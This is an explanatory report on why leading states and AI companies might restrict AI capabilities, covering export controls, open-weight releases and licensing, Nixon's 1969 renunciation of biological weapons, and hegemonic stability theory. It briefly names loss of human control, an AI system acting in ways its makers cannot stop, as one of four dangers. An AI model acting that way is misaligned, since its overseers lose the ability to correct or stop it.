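# Why leading AI powers might restrict AI capabilities, and whether that makes the world safer

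## What counts as a capability restriction, and who leads in AI

A capability restriction is any measure that limits who can build, obtain or use a given artificial intelligence (AI) capability. Governments write these restrictions into law, and companies apply them to their own products. By late 2026, some of the loudest calls for more restrictions came from the companies that build the most capable systems. A leading power is a state or company at or near the front of AI development. Why would one want to limit the technology it leads in, and do those limits make anyone else safer?

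The word "restraint" covers different kinds of acts. In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons, and it went on to destroy its own stock. In November 2026 it began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients. The chip rule restricts Chinese developers' access to computing power that American developers can still use.

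### Self-restraint, denial and motive

Self-restraint is a restriction that binds the leader itself, while denial binds others and lets the leader keep the capability. The difference depends on who has to go without the capability, which is clear when a stockpile is destroyed but often less clear in AI. A company that decides not to sell a powerful new model gives up revenue, but if its own engineers keep using the model, it has denied the capability to everyone else and kept it. A law that puts every developer through the same safety test formally binds the leader, but a leader whose models would have passed anyway gives up very little. Export controls are a form of denial by the government, but they also cost domestic chipmakers revenue when they lose foreign customers.

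Why a leader restricts AI is a separate question from who bears the burden. A selfish motive can have a good effect, since a company that guards its model files purely to protect a trade secret also keeps them from criminals. But a legislator who sincerely fears AI-designed pathogens may do harm by writing a testing rule so expensive that only a handful of firms can afford to comply.

People often confuse the motive for a restriction with its effect. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of models. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that firms shape the rules that are supposed to govern them. *AI leaders beg*, a column for the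 news site Axios (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), quotes his argument that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that makers of small custom models cannot. Sacks may well be right about the costs. But they would fall on small developers whether or not Amodei means what he says, so they are poor evidence about his motives, and his sincerity would not reduce them. Exempting small developers has a drawback too, since safety advocates have long worried about small models that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

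### Who leads in December 2026

The leading states in AI are the United States and China. Much of the American advantage lies in compute, the specialised chips and processing time that developers need to train and run AI models. Developers with more compute have generally built better models, and they can also run more of the experiments that lead to them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at over ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI's higher still.

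Press accounts of the AI contest vary. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that China was closing the technology gap. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Both accounts can be true, because the first describes the progress China had already made and the second is a forecast of what might happen next.

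The leading AI companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American, though which one ranks first depends on the test. On 17 November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis published a ranking, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the best model from any other company. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, using 206 tasks from eleven fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity.

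Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that a model acquires in training), so anyone can run or modify it and nobody can recall it. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it only through an interface that the developer controls. Open weights let users run a model privately, adapt it, and count on it not changing, and some safety research is impossible without them. The strongest open models, from Chinese firms such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), trail the best closed models by some months.

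The length of the lag in months is harder to estimate. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. In April, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on that index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored 159.4. The lag looks longer for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in October.

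The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in more detail. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, but AISI gives the network simulations less weight because it ran only a few of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

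One result suggests a larger gap. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October 2026 so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or held-out answers, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Even 12 points understates the gap, because it counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as open although its weights had not yet been released. The best model people could download was 26 points behind. Developers can tune models, knowingly or not, to public test questions, which may explain part of the increase. The evidence allows little more precision than saying that open models are some months behind closed ones.

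### Governments and companies want different things

A government cares about military strength, allies, jobs and the next election, while a company cares about customers, investors and staying ahead of competitors, several of which may be in the same city. They can support the same restriction for unrelated reasons, or disagree about one that looks good for "America" as a whole.

They disagree about how far American AI should spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the November chip rule in a statement that also commits the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS 2026). Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, rejects treating AI as an instrument of trade policy. He wants democracies to share chips freely among themselves and deny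 them to adversaries, and he credits existing export controls with a major part in the American lead. Epoch AI's spending figures are consistent with that, but Amodei has an interest in the controls because a rule that holds back Chinese developers benefits Anthropic, which competes with them. American chipmakers have the opposite interest because they want to sell to those developers.

### The instruments

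Leading powers have six main ways to restrict a capability.

- Chip export controls forbid or license the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to particular countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, liken chips to the uranium of the nuclear age and would have governments track shipments and build location reporting into the hardware to stop smuggling.
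- Protection of model weights means keeping thieves and spies away from the files. Whoever copies them has the model without the cost of training it.
- Limited release means that a developer keeps a model in-house, offers it only to chosen users, or sells access through its own interface. Control over access is what allows a developer to watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model.
- Limits on open weights would stop or delay publication of the most dangerous models. AISI describes the risk of misuse after such a release as persistent and irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models for cyber risk reportedly did not reach open models as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.
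- Licensing and testing rules make permission to release a model depend on an inspection, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft. Amodei proposes outside testing of every model above a set amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three.
- Agreed slowdowns commit several developers or states to hold back together. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold.

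An agreed slowdown needs verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping its word. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 and promised to police themselves. Two months later, VandeHei and Allen could cite no new law or real enforcement. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can work at all, because governments see the same systems as a route to military dominance and will keep racing for it.

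### Four dangers

A restriction might address any of four dangers, and its value depends on which.

The most familiar concern is misuse by weak actors. AI can supply skills that a small group lacks, such as virology or hacking, and so act as an equaliser, meaning a cheap weapon or capability that lets a weak actor threaten a strong one. According to an October 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

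Military planners worry most about war between rivals. If one state seems close to a decisive lead in AI, others may strike before the lead becomes permanent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect something similar with AI, with each power threatening to sabotage its rivals' data centres to deter them from seeking dominance. They think this standoff could be stable if the powers manage it carefully.

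Loss of human control means that an AI system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. Weapons that act only on orders do not pose this risk. Loss of control can start inside even the most careful company in the leading state, so keeping the technology from others does not directly prevent it.

The fourth danger is excessive concentration of power. Automated drones might carry out unlawful orders that soldiers would sometimes refuse, and software could watch a whole population at little cost. Amodei applies the worry to firms as well as governments, citing the East India Company as a precedent, and concludes that neither can safely have AI entirely to itself.

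A measure that reduces one of these dangers can easily make another worse. When a company keeps a strong model in-house, criminals cannot use it, but neither can anyone else outside the company. Publishing the weights makes the model available to attackers and defenders alike. The Next Web reports, for example, that the software platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Critics of open release respond that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. On that argument, the months by which open models trail closed ones are valuable because they give hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems before anyone can download the same capability for free.

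Denying chips to rivals involves a harsher tradeoff. Amodei argues that democracies should keep chips from their adversaries because a country three years behind in AI would be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. But the prospect of such a gap also gives Beijing a reason to act before it falls that far behind. If only one company slows down, it may be less likely to lose control of its own systems but may let a less careful company take the lead. A government that can block a dangerous model can also punish a company it dislikes, so Amodei would limit that power to the four risks he names.

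Protection from these dangers is often a public good, a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for it. If controls stop a terrorist from getting an engineered virus, countries that spent nothing on the controls avoid the epidemic too. Each country therefore has a reason to let others pay, and nobody may provide the protection unless one party gains enough from it to pay alone.

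There are three views on whether leading powers will restrict AI capabilities. The first is that a leader has so much to lose from cheap and dangerous AI that it will accept the burden of restrictions out of self-interest, which also protects others. The second is that restrictions mainly make the leader's position harder to challenge, while the dangers from its own systems remain. The third is that leaders gain more by spreading their technology than by restricting it, because customers and allies who build on it come to depend on them.

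## Why the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had lobbied for the decision because, he says, a cheap weapon of mass killing would have helped almost everyone except the United States. If that was also Nixon's reason, a leading power once gave up a dangerous technology out of self-interest and may have made other countries safer. But Nixon's officials recorded their discussions in detail, and most of that record concerns other reasons.

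### Bad publicity and a review

By 1969, the US Army had worked on biological weapons for about 25 years. It researched them at Fort Detrick in Maryland and could make them in quantity at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Wampler (2001) reports in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a guide to the declassified papers, that the stockpile included 220 pounds of anthrax. The Army also kept wheat rust, a crop disease, and replaced 16 tons of it a year because biological agents decay. It had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents such as nerve gas and mustard gas.

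Much of the public criticism was about chemical weapons. In March 1968 some 6,000 sheep died near the Army's proving ground at Dugway, Utah, apparently from nerve gas that an aircraft had sprayed in a test. American forces were also using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and many governments considered this illegal. On 30 April 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons. Laird was worried about the structure of the programmes, national policy and "our public posture". He expected more criticism and wanted a policy he could defend.

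Kissinger ordered the review, the first in more than 15 years, in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* on 28 May and gave the agencies until 5 September. Laird's own department was late with its contribution, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October. Meanwhile, Britain put forward a draft treaty against biological warfare in August, and the Soviet Union had its own proposal before the United Nations. Charles Yost, the American ambassador there, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if Washington still had no position.

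### The military case against the weapons

Over the summer, the president's science advisory committee had already finished a study recommending that the country renounce offensive biological warfare, stop buying material for it and destroy the stocks. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, endorsed those recommendations in a memorandum to Kissinger on 22 October. He also urged that the president publicise the decision widely, to overcome what he called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity" about American policy.

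The first military objection was that biological weapons act slowly. A disease has to incubate, so an attacked country might not know for days that anything had happened. DuBridge estimated that it would take perhaps two weeks for people to fall ill and another two for a reply in kind. A threat to retaliate with germs would therefore frighten an enemy much less than a threat to retaliate with missiles, which arrive in half an hour.

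Nobody could predict the effects either. Sunlight and weather can kill organisms in the air, and people's resistance to infection varies enormously. An attack meant to kill might kill very few people, and an agent chosen to make soldiers ill for a week could kill them if they inhaled it. Officers planning an air raid could not work out how many aircraft to send, because for most agents nobody knew how large a dose would infect a person.

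The third objection was that nuclear weapons could already serve the same purpose. In a summary for a meeting on 30 October, National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war and had "no clearly defined military utility". They thought incapacitating agents might help against a poor country that had no defences and could not retaliate, but only if the United States used them first. They also thought keeping either kind of weapon would do serious political damage.

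Jonathan Tucker, reviewing a history of the programme in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, wrote that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition". But this does not contradict the staff's view, because engineers can make a weapon work before anyone has found a use for it. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble getting any of the armed services to buy a biological weapon. The Army did know the infectious dose of tularemia (rabbit fever), because hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist conscientious objectors had volunteered to catch it, but as far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still did not want a tularemia weapon.

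### The meeting of 18 November

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reprints the paper that Kissinger sent Nixon before the final meeting, along with the minutes. The paper gave Nixon four choices on biological weapons: keep everything, keep only the incapacitating agents, do research for both attack and defence, or do research for defence alone. Kissinger recommended the last option, which every agency supported except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

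General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the stockpile, mainly as a deterrent. He said that if an enemy used biological weapons and the United States had none, it would have to respond with a massive conventional attack or with nuclear weapons, and a nuclear response could escalate. Pine Bluff could begin production within 30 days, but if it closed, reopening it would take two to three years. The agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year. He also noted that it was hard to find out what the Soviet Union had.

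Wheeler had little support. DuBridge doubted that the weapons were of any use in retaliation. Wheeler soon conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal research programme aimed at defence. Laird, the civilian head of Wheeler's own department, went further and said that biological weapons did not deter anyone and that the country should renounce them. He had told Kissinger by telephone the day before that "biological warfare cannot be supported by anyone". William Rogers, the secretary of state, said there was not really much disagreement.

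Laird cared more about chemical weapons. He thought the country needed them to deter a Soviet chemical attack in Europe, and he complained that people who opposed germ warfare went on to oppose chemical warfare too. He said the country was close to losing its chemical capability. Treating the two programmes separately would let the government drop its biological weapons, which it did not need, and defend its chemical ones. Nixon agreed that officials had mixed the two up. He also cared how the decision would look, and asked for a positive statement presenting it as "an example of the right leadership".

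Kissinger issued the decision a week later in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Its first instruction was to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare". The United States renounced all methods of biological warfare, lethal or not, and limited its biological programme to defensive research such as immunisation. The memorandum still allowed research into offensive uses where needed to develop a defence. The United States kept its chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. It had already promised not to use lethal chemicals first, and Nixon extended that promise to incapacitating chemicals, but not to tear gas or herbicides, which American forces were still using in Vietnam.

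In public, Nixon instead emphasized that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He described the danger fairly, and DuBridge had raised the possibility of epidemics at the meeting. The next day Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, his predecessor, could not have achieved as much.

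The attempt to protect the chemical arsenal was less successful than Laird had hoped. Mauroni writes that Congress and others never accepted the distinction between chemical and biological weapons, so plans to modernise chemical weapons ran into serious difficulty.

### The extension to toxins

The November decision did not settle what to do about toxins. These poisons are made by living things but cannot reproduce, so officials could plausibly classify them as chemical or biological. The Army had 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which causes botulism, and a few hundred pounds of another toxin that causes severe food poisoning.

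The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the right to make toxins by any method. The Defense Department was willing to give up toxins made from organisms but wanted to keep the option of synthesising them chemically. The State Department wanted to give up toxins altogether. Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard acknowledged in February 1970 that the United States did not yet know how to synthesise them, so his department was asking for a research programme and the right to use its results.

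Nixon gave them up altogether that month. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a February 2024 Statecraft interview, Meselson describes a paper he had written for Kissinger on the question. Most of it concerned technical matters such as the weight of artillery shells, but he had added a section on the president's authority and credibility. It borrowed a newspaper editorial's question of how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. Kissinger later told him that this section was the only part that mattered to Nixon.

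There is also a strategic argument for the simple rule. In 1969 Meselson quoted the economist Thomas Schelling to a Senate committee on why countries find it easier to agree on "no gas" than on some gas in some circumstances. A rule against toxins made by bacteria but not those synthesized in laboratories would have been very hard to enforce, because nobody on a battlefield could easily tell which kind had poisoned them.

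### Meselson's argument about cheap weapons

In the summer of 1963 Meselson was a consultant at the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where his superiors asked him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them and asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. When he visited Fort Detrick, a colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with false windows and a 10,000-gallon vessel inside for making anthrax. Meselson asked why the Army wanted it, and the colonel said anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

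Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. The high price of mass destruction protected the United States, which could afford nuclear weapons when most countries could not. In his view, Americans should want strategic weapons to be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us" or, failing that, affordable only to their friends as well. The worst outcome was a strategic weapon that anyone could have, which he compared to a hydrogen bomb that cost a dollar. The United States was paying to invent an anthrax bomb, which in this report's terms would be an equaliser.

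Meselson argued that the programme would hurt the United States even if it succeeded, because success would show other countries what was possible. On that view, the weapons' low price was a drawback, since it would make them easier for others to acquire. This objection goes further than the complaint that the weapons were useless. If that were the only problem, keeping them would do little harm, and Wheeler could reasonably say that $7 million a year was a small price for insurance.

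The argument depends on other countries not developing biological weapons anyway, because if they did, the United States could not keep the weapons expensive by abstaining. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, an edited version of his Senate testimony, Meselson said that the country's leading position gave it an important and possibly decisive influence on whether others took up such weapons. This view had some support, since Wheeler told Nixon that the American programme was the only one in the non-communist world, but Wheeler also said that he did not know what the Soviet Union had.

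Meselson was 94 when he gave the interview, more than half a century after the events, and he gets some details wrong. For example, he says Ronald Reagan proposed a missile defence treaty in the late 1960s. His testimony to senators is better evidence of what he thought at the time. He gave it in closed session on 30 April 1969, by coincidence the day Laird asked for the review. He said it would be lunatic to attack a nuclear power with germs, because its missiles would survive and it could retaliate with them. For poor and small countries without nuclear weapons, however, he said biological weapons had "certain advantages". When Senator Clifford Case asked whether such a country might use them to deter a first strike by a stronger one, Meselson said yes.

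### How much the argument mattered

Meselson did have access to Kissinger, the president's adviser. They had been friends at Harvard, and when they met by chance at Boston airport after Nixon's election, Kissinger asked him what to do about "your thing". Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson remembers the argument about cheap weapons as unbeatable. Wampler, however, describes the papers as showing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use, which is close to what the science advisers were saying anyway.

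*President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009), a case study for the National Defense University, lists the fear of cheap weapons among the reasons for the decision, along with the low military value of biological weapons, public relations, the protection of the chemical arsenal and the wish to avoid a bureaucratic fight. But as Tucker and Mahan summarise it, the options paper that the agencies completed in November does not include that fear among the arguments against keeping the weapons.

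The October staff summary called biological agents "relatively inexpensive" and noted that virtually any industrial nation could make them. Meselson had started from the same premises, but the staff did not draw his conclusion. They based their case on the weapons' doubtful military value and political disadvantages. Kissinger's paper for the president relied on the nuclear deterrent, the weapons' uncertain effects and the danger of escalation if the United States used them first. At the meeting on 18 November, nobody argued that the United States should avoid making mass killing cheap. Only Wheeler mentioned the weapons' low cost, and he thought it was a reason to keep them.

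This meeting was top secret, and the participants talked quite openly about public relations and saving the chemical arsenal. Officials sometimes leave their real reasons out of the minutes, but these officials had no obvious reason to hide a worry about weaker countries catching up, which would have sounded more respectable than either of those concerns. Kissinger may have had it in mind without saying so. Meselson remembers him as strongly opposed to a plan that would have given allies a share of control over nuclear weapons, so Kissinger probably did not need persuading that dangerous weapons should stay in few hands. Neither he nor Nixon mentions the 1969 decision in his memoirs.

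Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons also suggests that the argument carried limited weight. Chemical weapons have often been called the poor man's atomic bomb, and Meselson told the senators that they too had advantages for small countries, though fewer than biological weapons. If Nixon's main aim had been to keep equalisers out of the world, he would have had a reason to give up both, but he kept chemical weapons, which his generals wanted.

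The fear of cheap weapons was probably a supporting reason. Almost every agency had settled on defensive research for its own reasons, and the decision would probably have been the same if Meselson had never visited Fort Detrick. He may well have made it easier for Kissinger to recommend a policy that was already popular inside the government.

### The treaty and the Soviet programme

The Defense Department destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. It planned to cut its spending on biological research from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to hand Fort Detrick's laboratories and the Pine Bluff plant to the health department. The Central Intelligence Agency did not fully comply. In 1975 a Senate committee found that it had secretly kept a small collection that included smallpox, shellfish toxin and 100 grams of anthrax.

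The decision also made a treaty possible. The staff summary had pointed out that the United States could support the British draft treaty only if it limited itself to defensive research. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, and more than 100 countries signed it.

The convention has no real system of verification. The British draft had provided for the United Nations to investigate complaints, but not for on-site inspections. Tucker and Mahan attribute the weakness partly to Washington's having already disarmed. It had no biological weapons left to trade for inspections, and it was not going to rebuild them if Moscow refused. Nixon's advisers understood this problem with chemical weapons, and Kissinger warned in his paper that giving those up unilaterally would throw away a valuable bargaining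 counter. There was no such warning about biological weapons, presumably because nobody thought they would be worth much in a negotiation.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and by some estimates as many as 300, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The anthrax had escaped from a military plant, but the authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. The Russian government admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

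Tucker and Mahan report that Soviet officials believed the American renunciation was a hoax. They had some grounds for suspicion, because the Americans were still doing research, some of it secret, and had allowed themselves to study offensive uses for defensive purposes. A retired general who had run the American programme had also written in 1964 that brucellosis, a disease that causes long fevers, could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Wampler suggests that the discovery of the CIA's collection was probably another motive for the Soviet programme, but it cannot explain the programme's expansion, which was under way before the Senate committee published its findings. It is also unclear how much the suspicion influenced Soviet decisions, since officials who want a weapon find it convenient to believe that the other side is cheating.

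### Did it discourage other countries?

The Soviet case shows that the renunciation did not discourage everyone. Iraq and South Africa also built secret biological weapons programmes in the 1980s, while the convention was in force. Successes are much harder to count than these failures, because a country that considered biological weapons and decided against them has usually left no public record of the decision.

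Even if such countries exist, something other than the American decision may have changed their minds. In 1969 the staff of the National Security Council knew of no nation that considered biological weapons an important part of its security, so there was little demand to reduce. Generals elsewhere could see that the weapons were slow and unpredictable. The convention may have made a difference by adding the risk of being caught lying, which would damage a government in its other negotiations. A former Soviet negotiator told Meselson that this worry can be enough for a foreign ministry to argue against a weapons programme, even without inspections.

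When asked whether there would have been more proliferation without the convention, Meselson called it a very difficult question. He thinks the decision to have biological weapons is what matters, because they are not very hard to make after that, and that predicting such decisions is almost hopeless. He also worries that public warnings about the weapons give people the idea of acquiring them. If so, DuBridge's advice to publicise the renunciation carried a risk, although a secret renunciation could not have set an example or led to a treaty.

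We can be more confident that the decision had some direct benefit, whatever other countries did. The United States stopped building and testing biological weapons, so it was no longer refining a cheap method of mass killing that others could copy or steal.

### What made it easy

The United States gave up very little, because its biological weapons were slow and unpredictable and most of the armed services did not want to buy them. At the November meeting, only Wheeler argued for keeping them, and he withdrew part of his argument before the end.

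The United States also had substitutes for biological weapons. Its nuclear weapons could already destroy any country that attacked with germs, and they worked faster and more predictably than germs did. The Army still had nerve gas for the battlefield. Nixon could therefore tell the public that the country would not be at the mercy of an enemy who broke the rules, even though his intelligence chief knew very little about Soviet biological weapons.

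Few powerful people had a reason to fight for the programme. It was cheap, so few jobs or contracts depended on it. Nixon suggested moving some of the work to the health department, partly because this "relaxes the scientists". Chemical weapons had stronger support, and they survived the same meeting.

Finally, biological weapons offered weaker countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people. This gave the United States a reason to want the weapons eliminated everywhere, beyond its own lack of interest in using them, although this reason was a smaller part of the discussion than Meselson remembers. The low cost also made the ban harder to enforce, because a poor country can make such cheap weapons without attracting much attention.

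The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, even though it could have followed the American example without losing much military strength. It too had nuclear weapons, so by Meselson's reasoning it had the same interest in keeping mass destruction expensive.

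## The view that a leader's self-interest can supply safety

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to rid the world of biological weapons, but in the same years they were much more successful at stopping the spread of nuclear ones. Although they were enemies, and each kept thousands of warheads for use against the other, they worked together because both expected to be worse off if many more countries got the bomb.

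People who think leading powers might make AI safer for selfish reasons can point to this history.

### A leader that pays for order

The argument draws on hegemonic stability theory, the claim in political science that international order is most reliable when one state, the hegemon, is strong enough to provide it and gains enough to want to. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave an early version in *The World in Depression* (1973), his account of the 1930s slump. Its main lesson, as quoted by the Independent Institute, was that "for the world economy to be stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer". The stabiliser had to keep its market open to goods that nobody else would buy, make long-term loans abroad when business was bad, and lend in a panic when everyone else refused. By 1929 Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was unwilling.

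Suppose that enforcing a ban on some weapon is worth 100 to the world and costs 30. A leader that receives 40 of the benefit can pay the whole cost and still gain 10. Other countries receive 60 and pay nothing. The leader may resent this, but it would lose its gain of 10 if it stopped. But if its share of the benefit falls to 25, it would lose 5 by paying alone and will probably stop, even though the ban is still worth far more to the world than it costs.

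American scholars began to worry about this kind of decline in the 1970s. Cohen (2008) recounts in *International Political Economy* that the political scientist Robert Keohane had compared postwar America to "Gulliver among the Lilliputians", but by then its advantage over other countries seemed to be shrinking.

Other versions of the theory put more weight on what the leader gains. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that free trade needs a dominant state to create and maintain it. A large, advanced economy gains political power from open trade because smaller countries come to depend on its market more than it depends on theirs. Robert Gilpin applied similar reasoning to international order in general, arguing that strong states build institutions that serve their own interests, and that when power shifts, newly strong states try to change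 the rules. On this view, a leader provides safety to other countries only when it wants that safety for itself.

The historical support for Krasner's argument was weak. According to *Problematic Lucidity* (2011), a retrospective on his article, only three of the six cases he discussed fit his claim.

### Two powers can share the cost

The ban in the example can survive a fall in the leader's share to 25 if a second power also receives 25. The two can split the cost, pay 15 each and gain 10 each. Neither can leave the cost to the other, because a power paying alone would lose 5 and stop. If the 100 were divided equally among ten countries, each would gain 7 by sharing the cost, but any one could drop out and expect the other nine to carry on. Small groups have an advantage because every member knows that its own contribution matters.

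Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used simple formal models to make this objection to the theory. Its supporters had assumed that countries could not act together without a dominant state. Once he dropped that assumption, a leader's decline could produce a result that was fairer and better for the group as a whole.

Snidal also distinguished benevolent leaders from coercive ones. A benevolent leader provides order itself and everyone gains, while a coercive leader makes others contribute and may keep most of the benefit. Coercion can therefore leave other countries better or worse off. In the example, a leader that receives only 25 could still enforce the ban by taking 10 from the other countries. They would keep 65 of their 75 and be better off than with no ban, but they would be worse off if the leader took 80.

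Rules may also survive the decline of the state that made them. Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), argued that international rules are easier to maintain than to create. Suppose 10 of the 30 in the example went on training inspectors and agreeing on definitions. Once governments have spent that money, maintaining the rules costs only 20, so a leader that receives 25 will pay for it even though it would not have paid 30 to create them.

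Keohane also distinguished cooperation from harmony. Countries are in harmony if each helps the others simply by doing what it wants. When their policies conflict, they need to cooperate by adjusting them. Two rival powers may therefore still be able to cooperate, though their rivalry makes the bargaining harder.

A more awkward problem is whether a dominant country would punish those who break its rules. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* (Eichengreen, 1987) describes two countries that both benefit from stable exchange rates. Either can devalue its currency to win exports from the other, but this makes the monetary system less stable, which harms each country in proportion to its size.

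To illustrate Eichengreen's model, suppose that devaluing wins a country business worth 20 but does 100 of damage, shared in proportion to size, and that a small country makes up a tenth of the world economy and a large one the rest. The small country gains 20 by devaluing and suffers only 10 of the damage. The large country could devalue to win the business back, but it doesn't, because it would suffer 90 of the further 100 of damage. If the two countries were the same size, neither would devalue, because each would suffer 50 of damage to gain 20. Eichengreen concludes that a system of similar-sized countries is the most likely to be stable. He also found that Britain and the United States had needed negotiation and help from others even when they were dominant.

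*Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa, 2011) describes how critics have also questioned whether free trade is a public good. A country can open its market to some countries and close it to others. The theory seems to fit protection from dangerous weapons better, because no government can exclude its neighbours from that protection.

*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) gives two reasons why the strongest states do the most to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Their interests are closest to those of the international system as a whole, and they have the most freedom of action to lose. A small state's bomb constrains a country that can send its army anywhere in the world more than it constrains a country whose army never leaves home.

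### The bargain of 1968

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. Many critics charge that it preserves the inequality between these five countries and the rest.

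Unlike Nixon's decision on biological weapons, the treaty works mostly by denying nuclear weapons to other countries. The superpowers kept their own arsenals and never delivered the disarmament they had promised. Keeping those arsenals may have made cooperation easier, since neither superpower had to trust the other with its survival, and both would still have their missiles if a third country cheated.

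The same terms could not persuade every country. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a contract that the superpowers offered to countries caught in local arms races. In his model, the superpowers offer a reward for giving up the bomb and threaten a penalty for staying out of the treaty. A country accepts if the reward and penalty together are at least as large as the intensity of its rivalry with its neighbour minus the cost of building a bomb. Countries that join might still cheat, so the superpowers also need inspections and a further penalty for any country they catch.

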